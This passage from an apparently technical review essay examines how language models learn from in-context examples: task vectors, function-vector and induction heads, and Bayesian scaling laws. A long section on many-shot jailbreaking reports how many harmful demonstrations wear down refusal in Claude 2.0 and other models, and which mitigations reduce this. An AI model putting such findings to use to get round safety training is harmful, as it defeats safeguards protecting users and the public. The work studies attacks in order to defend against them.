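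Both models had been instruction-tuned, and in 2023 instruction tuning had kept PaLM from following swapped labels. The swap may have been easier to follow here because "assassination" and "terrorism" are not opposites, and because the examples closely resembled the question. Still, this result can't show whether the models copied the labels, learned a new mapping, or inferred that the examples were a better guide to the task than the definitions. The same is true whenever a model follows swapped labels. The result is easier to interpret when wrong labels don't affect a model's answers, since this suggests that the model recognised a task it had already learned.

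Mishra and colleagues came closer to testing copying directly by taking a simple vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, without using a language model. On two of their three datasets, this vote achieved 74–93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from the examples in its prompt, so copying could account for most of that improvement. The language models had the biggest advantage over the vote when the retrieved examples had different labels, and little or none when they all had the same label.

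## What is found inside models when they follow examples

If a model infers a task from examples, researchers should be able to move its internal summary of the task into a prompt without examples and see the model do the task there. If it instead looks up earlier text for each question, anything they move should help little, because the new prompt has no examples to look up.

To tell whether a model has inferred the task or is copying the pattern, we can test whether its answer still depends on the examples after it has processed them. Attention to the examples is weak evidence of copying, because a model would also have to read them to infer the task.

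### Removing parts and transplanting them

Researchers mostly use two kinds of intervention. In an ablation, they disable part of the network to see which abilities get worse, as when Crosbie and Shutova switched off induction heads. In a transplant, they save an activation from one run of the model and insert it into another run, as Tao and colleagues did with odd labels.

An ablation can show that the rest of the network depends on the disabled part, but it can miss this dependence because another part may do the same job. Olsson and colleagues note that a mechanism might rely on two heads but work reasonably well with only one. The choice of measure can also mislead. When they disabled most of the other attention heads in a small model, in-context learning appeared to improve. They attribute this to the model becoming worse at ordinary prediction, which left more for the context to contribute.

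A successful transplant can show that an activation carries enough information to cause a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that activation, since it may usually get the information another way. A failed transplant shows even less, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or moved only part of what the model uses.

### A task in one vector

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports the best-known transplant experiment. An example prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". The experiment has four steps.

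1. Replace the real question, corn, with a dummy question such as plum, and run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Save the activation at the last arrow in one of the middle layers. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone, with no examples.
4. When the second run reaches the same layer, overwrite the arrow's activation with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.

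The dummy question ensures that the vector can't already contain the answer for corn. The second run has no examples to copy from. If the model still answers "Yellow", the vector must have carried something about the task. In symbols, the hypothesis is

T(S, x) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

Here T is the whole model, S the demonstrations, x the question and θ the task vector. The early layers compute A, which turns the demonstrations into θ, and the later layers compute f, which applies θ to the question.

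Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 simple tasks, such as naming a capital or translating a French word, with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The transplant kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, accuracy was 10–20%. Different examples of the same task also gave similar vectors. When the researchers converted the vector for the capital-city task into words, the ten closest included "capital", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The ten also included "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", so the vector may have kept traces of particular examples or answers.

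Hendel and colleagues tested whether models rely on the vector when examples are available by making the two conflict. They gave a model examples of picking the last item in a list, but inserted the vector for picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time, whereas without the inserted vector it picked the last item 95% of the time. The later layers therefore made little use of the examples. But overwriting the arrow's activation also deletes whatever the early layers had gathered there, so the unaltered model could still have looked up something useful before that point.

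Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar summary to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrated the same task. Then they gave the model a prompt with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads (out of 448) with the largest effect. The sum is the function vector, which they added to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers.

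| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

These accuracies are averages over six tasks. They cover only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

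The vector also works in text that doesn't resemble a list of examples. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x. With the function vector for opposites, the model gave the word's opposite 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector. Even when the sentence asked for a synonym, the model with the vector gave the opposite 53% of the time.

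This is hard to explain as copying, because the new text contains no earlier example to match. Averaging over many prompts should also remove most of what was particular to any one of them, leaving mainly the task they share.

Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. But the models almost certainly knew these tasks from pretraining, so this is better evidence that models pick out a familiar task than that they infer a new one. Gibson and colleagues similarly found that the task vector served only for memorised chains in the small models they studied.

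The task vector may also be less abstract than its name suggests. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations before it. Transplanting the vector into a new prompt would then carry over something like a blended example. The model could still apply this summary to any question, but without necessarily having identified the task.

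### Which heads the answers depend on

If models rely on a summary of the task, the heads that supply it, called function-vector heads, should matter more than the heads that copy. The ablations by Yin and Steinhardt, described earlier, support this for models with more than a billion parameters. The advantage of function-vector heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

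The comparison between function-vector heads and induction heads isn't entirely even. The function-vector heads were chosen by how much they helped with few-shot questions, and the induction heads by where they attended in repeated random text. The function-vector heads' larger effect on few-shot accuracy is therefore unsurprising. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

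Function-vector heads are chosen by a score that uses each head's average output over many prompts. That average can't contain a label that the head looked up for one particular question, so a head with a high score must supply something useful that is the same for every question, as a summary of the task would be. The same head might also look up labels, and disabling it would remove both contributions.

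During training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. They suggest that copying may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads formed, well before the function-vector heads appeared, so copying or something that develops alongside it may explain the early improvement.

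A second possibility is that function-vector heads combine copying with some other mechanism. If so, heads that do no copying should matter less, but disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. The idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads also doesn't explain every case, because some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads during training.

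Şahin and colleagues tested the stepping-stone idea more directly by training a model with less reward for copying. Only one of its attention heads became strong at finding earlier matches, compared with 12 of 128 in the normally trained model. Six of the ten best matching heads in the model with suppressed copying lowered the probability of the token they had found instead of raising it. Function-vector heads formed anyway, and the model still depended on them for tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. These heads therefore don't need a phase of strong copying to develop.

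The effect of suppressing copying on individual tasks varied widely. The table gives accuracy with five examples.

| Task | Normal training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of five words | 96% | 17% |
| Find the person's name in a text | 72% | 20% |
| Label sentiment | 65% | 17% |
| Label sentiment when no example has the right label | 3% | 37% |
| Name a country's capital | 30% | 42% |
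| Put a verb in the past tense | 55% | 78% |

The two sentiment rows show that the normal model labelled sentiment fairly well, but almost never gave the right label when that label was missing from the examples. It seems to have relied on taking a label from the prompt, whereas it could name capitals and form past tenses without taking the answers from there.

The first version of *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) concluded that copying is "not essential" for learning these other abilities. The current version makes only the safer claim that the link between the two is weaker than researchers had thought. Some matching survived the suppression, and part of it may arise without being rewarded in training. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained early layer into a network with random weights, some of the random heads weakly matched earlier text. A weak form of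 copying could therefore still have helped the model learn the other abilities.

### Copying a word or copying its meaning

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that concept induction heads work alongside token induction heads, which copy single tokens. A word often takes up several tokens. "Waxwing" can split into "w", "ax" and "wing", which a token induction head copies one at a time. A concept induction head attends to the end of the earlier word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word, and copies that meaning. The researchers searched for concept heads by looking for heads that raised the probability of "ax" while the model was still at the position before "w".

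They then disabled each kind of head in Llama 2 7B. One set of prompts listed ten words in a foreign language followed by their English translations, and others used synonyms, opposites or plain repetition. Without the concept heads, the model did worse at translations, synonyms and opposites but could still repeat nonsense. Without the token heads, it could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate and give synonyms and opposites. It could repeat ordinary English words with either kind disabled, presumably because the other kind was enough. Two of the three other models behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia were less clear.

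With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", left out a phrase and rearranged the rest. Llama 3 8B, repeating a Python loop, produced shorter code meant to do the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which brain damage leaves a person able to grasp a word's meaning but not its spelling or sound, as when one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

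This is good evidence that models can copy meanings as well as tokens, but the same heads matter for translations, synonyms and opposites. Retrieving the meaning of "hot" doesn't determine whether the model should answer with its French equivalent or with "cold". Something else must select the operation, and a function vector is an obvious candidate.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes another loose kind of copying, in transformers trained on algebra problems whose symbols have no fixed meaning. These models learned ordinary induction-style copying and also a "commutative" version, which reuses a known result when the two symbols appear in the opposite order. The paper argues that reasoning from context goes beyond copying. Commutative copying is more than a lookup because it involves a rule about when to ignore order, but the model still takes its answer from the prompt.

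### Finding the possible labels and choosing one

The evidence for copying is strongest in classification tasks, and there too different attention heads seem to handle different parts of the task. Yang, Cho and Inoue searched separately for heads that help with task recognition, which here means only finding the possible labels, and heads that help with task learning, which means choosing the right label.

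They use the fact that each word in a model's vocabulary has an output vector. The further the model's final activation points along a word's vector, the more probable the word becomes. Together, the vectors of the labels in a prompt span a small space, such as a plane when there are two labels. For a head with output a, the two scores are

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average of a · (u_right − u_wrong) over the wrong labels, divided by ‖Pa‖

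Pa is the part of the output that lies in the label space, and u_right and u_wrong are the output vectors of the right label and a wrong one. Suppose that the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are perpendicular and have length 1. A head that adds 3 to "positive" and 2.9 to "negative" has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0.02. It makes both labels much more probable than other words but hardly favours either. A head that adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative" scores 1.4 on both measures and does much more to decide the answer.

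In tests with eight demonstrations, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. The way induction heads work may explain this. The film-review prompt ends with a colon, and a colon also comes before every earlier label, so a head that matches the colon will raise the probability of both "positive" and "negative".

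Yang, Cho and Inoue think this reconciles earlier findings, in which some researchers saw induction heads promote the right label while Halawi and colleagues found that "false induction heads" in late layers copy wrong ones. It also changes how to interpret the experiments with random labels, because heads that copy may produce part of the task recognition those experiments seemed to reveal.

Recognition heads may explain how task vectors work in classification. Without examples, a model's final activation lies mostly outside the label space. Adding the output of recognition heads moves it into that space, and the model can then answer. This can't fully explain other tasks, because a list of cities, for example, doesn't indicate which one is the capital of Kenya. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often carry information about the possible answer words, but that this information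 alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector.

Yin and Steinhardt found that the top induction heads and the top function-vector heads didn't overlap at all in seven of their 12 models. This is a weaker result than the strong overlap that Yang, Cho and Inoue cite them as finding. So it remains unclear how much the heads that find the possible labels overlap with those that supply a function vector.

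### When the summary exists

The transplants by Hendel and colleagues used the token just before the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also tested other positions, using Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and prompts made of lines beginning "Q:" and "A:". A vector taken from the colon just before an answer could carry the task to a new prompt. Vectors from the other formatting tokens, whether before or after the question, almost never could, except on a few tasks.

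A simple classifier could still tell almost perfectly from the activations at these tokens which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. Differences in vocabulary between tasks could have made this easier, but accuracy stayed high for tasks that shared a vocabulary. A classifier's success at identifying a task from an activation is therefore weak evidence that the activation makes the model do the task.

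Li and colleagues also found that vectors from prompts with more examples worked better on 12 of the 14 tasks, as expected if the vectors summarise accumulating evidence. The other two tasks were to count the colours or fruits in a three-word list. The models counted better with more examples, but even with 32, the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. Counting may require several steps that a single vector cannot trigger.

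When the examples in a prompt applied a different operation to each word in the question, the vector from the colon carried only the first operation. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas between the answers, but transplanting only those vectors did not fully restore the later answers.

These results suggest that the model forms a summary of the task each time it needs one, rather than reaching one conclusion about the task and continuing to act on it. The model may therefore need to go back to its examples repeatedly during a long reply. This is still different from copying, because the summary works for questions the model had not seen when it formed the summary. Li and colleagues used simple tasks and moved one token's activation at one layer, so they could easily have missed a summary spread over several places.

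In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied what a model tracks over a longer text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it in a separate run to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. Linear predictors could estimate these ratings from the model's activations when it read the story without the rating question, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model seems to track a story's mood without being asked about it.

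Bigelow and colleagues describe these ratings as beliefs, and changes in them as a path through a space of concepts. They see this as an extension of the Bayesian account. But nobody knows what rating an ideal reasoner would give after each sentence, so the experiment can't show that the model updates as Bayes' rule requires. The experiment also used no demonstrations, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models infer a task or copy a pattern.

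They tried to change the model's rating of an emotion, such as sadness, by adding the direction that best predicted it to the model's activations. This had little effect at a single layer, because later layers corrected for it, but it worked when they added the direction at seven layers in a row. A different direction, calculated from the difference between average activations for contrasting texts, worked at one layer. Some of the failed transplants in other experiments might therefore have succeeded with a different vector or with more layers. The changes also spread to related emotions, so raising the model's sadness rating for a story raised its anger rating too.

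### Inferring the task and still getting it wrong

A model may extract exactly the right summary of the examples and still not use it well. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) redesigned small transformers so that they had to infer the task. An ordinary transformer can attend directly to the examples when it processes the question. In the altered version, one network compressed the examples into a short vector, and a second network received only that vector and the question, so it could not look up similar examples.

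They trained both versions from scratch on tasks with a known hidden variable, including linear regression, classification, visual puzzles from intelligence tests and a dataset on switching off genes. They tested the regression and classification models on inputs spread three times as widely as in training, and the puzzle and gene models on new combinations of familiar parts. If looking up examples is a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar questions, the altered version should have done better.

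The transformer with the compressed vector did not do better than the ordinary one. On regression, both got much worse with unfamiliar inputs, the ordinary transformer slightly less so. Both did fairly well on the other tasks. Yet on most tasks, a simple linear readout could recover the right hidden variable from the compressed vector. Changing the vector also changed the answers in the right way, which is better evidence that the vector contained the variable than the readout alone. Rewarding the model directly for identifying the hidden variable hardly helped.

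The problem was in the second network. In linear regression, for instance, the correct calculation multiplies the hidden weights by the input and adds up the results. When Mittal and colleagues built this calculation into the model, so that it only had to infer the weights, it handled the wider inputs well. The same approach worked on most of the tasks for which they knew the correct calculation, but not on nonlinear regression, where the hidden variable was probably too hard to infer.

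These were small models, each trained on one kind of task, and a large language model may have learned better ways to use what it infers. The result still weakens de Wynter's argument that falling accuracy on less familiar problems is a sign that a model relies on surface regularities. Accuracy can also fall when a model has inferred the task correctly but has learned to apply it only to familiar kinds of input.

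## How refusal weakens as demonstrations accumulate

In most of the experiments described so far, the examples competed only with the model's existing knowledge. Examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests compete with post-training, in which developers train the model to refuse such requests. Researchers can count how many examples it takes before the model stops refusing.

### The measurements on Claude 2.0

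In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on four categories of harmful request. Before each request, the prompt showed an assistant answering other harmful requests. The table gives the compliance rate, the share of requests the model answered instead of refusing.

| Demonstrations | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violence and hate |
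|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 18% | 8% | 12% | 4% |
| 64 | 37% | 33% | 31% | 14% |
| 128 | 51% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| 205 | 73% | 68% | 57% | 39% |

A developer who tested the model with eight demonstrations would have found almost nothing wrong. Anil and colleagues used prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no sign that the rates of harmful responses were levelling off.

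They also showed several models demonstrations of an assistant giving malign answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, then asked the models similar questions. After around 128 demonstrations, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 nearly always gave the malign answer. This is a less serious failure than writing out harmful instructions. A separate group within the team used its own code to repeat the main experiment on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Claude 2.0 complied 31% of the time after 128 demonstrations.

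### The fitted curve

Compliance rates reveal little when they are close to zero, because a model can become ten times likelier to misbehave without doing so once in a few hundred trials. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gave to particular harmful answers. The results fitted a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-probability of the answer, averaged over many questions. It is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. On the right, C is the size of the first term with one demonstration, when n^(−α) equals 1 and the right side equals C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the first term shrinks. If α is 0.5, four times as many demonstrations halve it. K is the value the right side approaches as demonstrations are added. If K is zero, the harmful answer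 eventually becomes almost certain, but if K is positive, its probability never rises above e^(−K).

When K is zero, the formula becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes:

log(negative log-probability) = log C − α log n

The intercept is log C and the slope is −α. A high intercept means the behaviour starts out rare, and a steep slope means demonstrations quickly make it more common. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with no demonstrations. The formula has no finite value there, but they also fitted a variant that does.

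For a written answer, the curve tracks the probability of one exact text, so it does not directly predict the compliance rate. The negative log-probability of that text can reach several hundred because the same content could be worded in many other ways. The formula translates simply into how often the model misbehaves only for something like a yes-or-no question.

Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form for harmless tasks, using six datasets that included trivia, common sense and logical reasoning. They tested the model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0. They take the similarity as some evidence that the same mechanisms produce both sets of curves, though quite different processes can produce such a curve. If they are right, it will be hard to stop a model learning harmful behaviour from its prompt without also making it worse at learning useful things.

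Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of misbehaving. This may not be a general rule, because in an older family of models, results on two ordinary tasks fitted a formula in which model size changed the floor K but not the speed of learning.

### Why a higher intercept only delays the behaviour

Anil and colleagues tracked these curves as models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary assistant conversations. The intercept rose, so the models gave harmful answers to short prompts less often, but the slope hardly changed.

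They then added many-shot prompts to the training. In supervised fine-tuning, each prompt contained up to ten demonstrations, many of them harmful, followed by a good reply for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a smaller version of Claude 2.0 received prompts of similar length, and the training penalised harmful replies. Both methods again raised the intercept but left the slope on harmful prompts about the same, with no noticeable change in K.

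As an invented example, suppose a model gives a harmful yes-or-no answer with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The table compares three ways training could change the curve.

| Demonstrations | Before training | Higher intercept (C = 8) | Flatter slope (α = 0.05) | Higher floor (C = 2, K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 3% | 8% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 4% | 11% |
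| 256 | 78% | 61% | 5% | 12% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 6% | 13% |

With one demonstration, raising the intercept looks by far the most effective, making the harmful answer about 55 times rarer. But the model still reaches every earlier level of misbehaviour with four times as many demonstrations, so the probability of a harmful answer passes 50% at about 133 demonstrations instead of 33. Flattening the slope doesn't change the result with one demonstration, but it would take more than a million billion demonstrations for the probability to pass 50%. With the higher floor, the probability never exceeds 14%.

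A delay can be enough if the prompt has no room for the extra demonstrations, and Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might suffice for models with a limited context window. But context windows have grown, and a window of a million tokens would hold roughly 3,000 demonstrations of the length used in the Claude 2.0 experiment.

Later work contradicts the finding that training can't change the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot prompts that ended in a good reply, normal conversations and number puzzles. The slope became much flatter on all four test sets, and on three of them further demonstrations no longer made harmful replies more likely. After 48 demonstrations of an assistant insulting its user, a judge model rated 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate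 and 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On one set of harmful requests, the figure rose from 56% to 98%.

After fine-tuning, the model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before and refused fewer harmless requests. The feared trade-off between safety and in-context learning didn't appear, but a single task is weak evidence against it.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because it also included prompts with unfamiliar speaker labels. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Their training prompts held up to 49 or 65 demonstrations, depending on the dataset, and their tests stopped at 48. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested with up to 30. A curve that is flat within the range covered by training could still start to fall beyond it. On the one test set where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery project that harmful replies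 would begin at around 256 demonstrations, which would need about four times the context length they had.

### Warnings and examples of refusal

A developer can also add text to the prompt without retraining the model. Anil and colleagues tried two additions with Claude 2.0 and 205 harmful demonstrations. Placing 20 examples of refusal at the start only lowered the compliance rate from 61% to 54%. The rate fell to 2% when they instead placed a warning before and after the prompt, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. They left open how often the warning would make the model refuse harmless requests.

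The refusals had about the small effect we would expect if the model weighed all the examples equally, since the harmful examples outnumbered them ten to one. The warning's large effect is harder to explain as copying, because the warning contains no refusal to copy. The warning gives the model a reason to distrust the demonstrations, so they should count for less as evidence of how the assistant behaves. The model may also have just followed the latest instruction.

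Position could explain much of the difference, since part of the warning came at the end of the prompt and all the refusals came at the start. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a single example of refusal at different positions in a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with 63.5% of the harmful requests without the example, 58% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful demonstrations, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the user's request.

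A refusal just before the reply does not make the model refuse everything. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. If the model gave every example equal weight, one refusal would not outweigh dozens of harmful answers. As with Liu's animal labels, copying from the most recent match explains the refusal's effect more easily than inference does.

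Chen and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that harmful demonstrations act like a small amount of harmful fine-tuning. They recorded two models' activations on the same harmful question after 1 to 16 demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the activations moved steadily away from those typical of harmful requests and towards those typical of harmless ones. The observation is useful, but their mathematical argument adds little to it. The argument defines the new activation as the one a training step would produce, so it assumes what it is meant to prove. Its formula also averages over the demonstrations, and an average has no obvious reason to grow as similar demonstrations are added.

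This movement could mean that the model no longer represents the question as harmful, or that it still does but has become less likely to refuse. Only the second explanation would fit a persona that knowingly helps with harmful requests, and activations projected onto two dimensions can't distinguish the two.

### Whether length alone weakens refusal

More demonstrations also make a prompt longer, and length alone might weaken refusal, whatever the examples contain. Kim, Lee and colleagues make the strongest case for this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025). They tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. When they varied the number of demonstrations but kept the length constant, the compliance rate changed little. The rate was often just as high when they replaced the harmful demonstrations with harmless questions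 and answers or with ordinary prose, and in Llama models it was frequently higher.

The finding that length matters more than the number of demonstrations doesn't rule out inference, because longer examples also carry more evidence in Xie and colleagues' theorem. The results with harmless text are a more serious challenge to inference. Harmless questions and answers might still teach a model that this assistant answers everything, but a passage of prose contains no assistant whose behavior the model could infer.

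But most of these prompts also began with an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. When Kim, Lee and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. So the experiments mostly show how length affects a model's resistance to a malicious instruction. The compliance rate also rose, fell and rose again as the prompts got longer, whereas in Claude 2.0 it increased steadily.

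Without instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant after harmful demonstrations but not after harmless ones, which is closer to what one would expect from in-context learning. Instruction tuning reversed this pattern, so the surprising effect of harmless text may be a by-product of how Meta trained these models. *LongSafety* (2025) gives this idea some support. It paired requests with increasingly long passages and found that the Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe, while for other models the text's relevance to the request seemed to matter more than its length.

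Irrelevant padding affects refusal differently across models, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain why refusal weakens. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by adding up to 200,000 tokens of random text after each harmful task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to half that or less. GPT-5 refused nearly as often with padding as without it.

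The padding also damaged the agents' general abilities. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. A change in refusal at these lengths may therefore be one effect of a model's reduced ability to follow its task.

Prompt length can affect refusal, but not in the same direction for every model, so it can't fully explain why Claude 2.0 refused less as demonstrations accumulated. Demonstrations from a single unrelated category had little effect on that model, even though they also lengthened the prompt. Length also seems unlikely to be the main cause because adding a single refusal to the end of Chen and colleagues' prompts restored refusal almost completely, even though it made the prompts slightly longer.

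### Newer models

The 2024 percentages no longer describe current models. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* says the company had already put some mitigations in place when it announced the results, and several later models are much more resistant. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 10.7% of harmful requests after 256 demonstrations and DeepSeek-V3 with 12.1%. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that the compliance rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, stayed low with up to 128 demonstrations.

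In the same tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied about 10% of the time, but with only 32 demonstrations. Claude 2.0 had complied between 4% and 18% of the time with the same number, so these results don't show progress. The warning that larger models might be more vulnerable looks less worrying because Llama 3.1 8B did far worse in these tests than the commercial models. Differences in training seem to have mattered more than size.

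Two results from 2026 cover stronger models but concern harmful requests more generally. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack it ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model handled harmful multi-turn conversations about as well as Mythos 5, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

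A low compliance rate in a commercial product also doesn't show what has changed inside the model. A company can use a separate filter to block prompts or replies, which is why Kim, Lee and colleagues excluded most commercial models from their experiments. Even without a filter, a model that refuses after 256 demonstrations might have a flatter slope or only a higher intercept. Telling these apart would require measuring the probability of harmful answers at many prompt lengths, as Anil and colleagues did for Claude 2.0.

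## What the shape of the learning curve can and cannot show

The power law that Anil and colleagues fitted to Claude 2.0 describes how quickly demonstrations make a behaviour more likely. Its shape does not settle how models use their examples, because some kinds of copying produce nearly the same curve as inference. Several groups have tried to derive such curves from Bayes' rule, and their formulas fit well, but so do formulas that involve no inference.

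### A curve derived from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, worked out what the curve would look like if the model were an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In the simplest case, the reasoner has to decide between the task behind the demonstrations and a rival. After n demonstrations, it gives the next one a probability of

p(n) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

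Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors on the right task and the rival, and P₊ and P₋ are the per-example probabilities of a demonstration under each. K is the efficiency, or how much the model learns from each demonstration. Real demonstrations contain many tokens and some are more informative than others, so one demonstration may count for more or less than one full update.

The formula is a weighted average of P₊ and P₋, with weights from the log-odds calculation. Suppose ρ₊ is 1 in 1,000, P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.4 and K is 1. Each demonstration then doubles the odds on the right task. The probability starts at 40%, reaches about 60% after ten demonstrations and is almost 80% after twenty. If K were 0.1, reaching those levels would take 100 and 200 demonstrations.

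Arora and colleagues compared this law with three others: the power law, a version of the power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve, which is a standard S-shape not based on a theory of learning. They fitted all four to results from seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on two reasoning tests, three sets of questions about malign personality traits, and a set of harmful requests.

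The average error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the levelling power law and 0.168 for the plain power law. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The four tended to fit well or badly in the same cases. All had errors of around 0.01 for Llama 3.1 405B on questions about Machiavellianism, and above 1.2 for Gemma 2B on harmful requests. For every language model, the fit was worst on harmful requests.

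The Bayesian law did better at extrapolation, at least on artificial data. Arora and colleagues trained small models on GINC, the dataset Xie and colleagues designed, and fitted each law to the first 5% of the curve. On the remaining 95%, the error was 0.049 for the Bayesian law, 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. But when they used the first 10%, the power law did slightly better on average. A more flexible version of the Bayesian law, with fewer simplifying assumptions, had the largest error in the 5% test, at 0.182. This suggests the simpler version succeeded in large part because it has few parameters to estimate. GINC also suits the law unusually well, because every document comes from one of five hidden sources.

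The true priors in GINC are known because the researchers drew the documents equally from the five sources. The fitted priors came out noisy but roughly equal. Nobody can check the fitted priors of a real model this way.

This matters for Arora and colleagues' conclusion about post-training. They fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior on unsafe behaviour, but enough demonstrations still brought the behaviour back. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes only the prior, not the model's knowledge of each task.

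The fitted values don't support the word "only". For the questions about narcissism, efficiency fell from 0.109 to 0.026, while the per-example probabilities rose from 0.53–0.62 to almost 1. For harmful requests, efficiency more than doubled and the per-example probability fell from 0.85 to 0.39. These changes are hard to interpret because the speed of learning depends on K × log(P₊/P₋), so a change in one factor can offset a change in the other. The safer conclusion is that the unsafe behaviour remained learnable from the prompt. For harmful requests, though, the researchers measured the probability that a reply would begin "Here is how", not whether the model went on to give harmful instructions.

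Arora and colleagues say that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

### A power law from averaging

An appendix to the paper by Anil and colleagues describes a toy model that produces a power law without weighing any hypotheses. Early layers gather the information in each demonstration at its last token. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to all of these tokens and averages their information. The remaining layers compute the answer from this average and the question.

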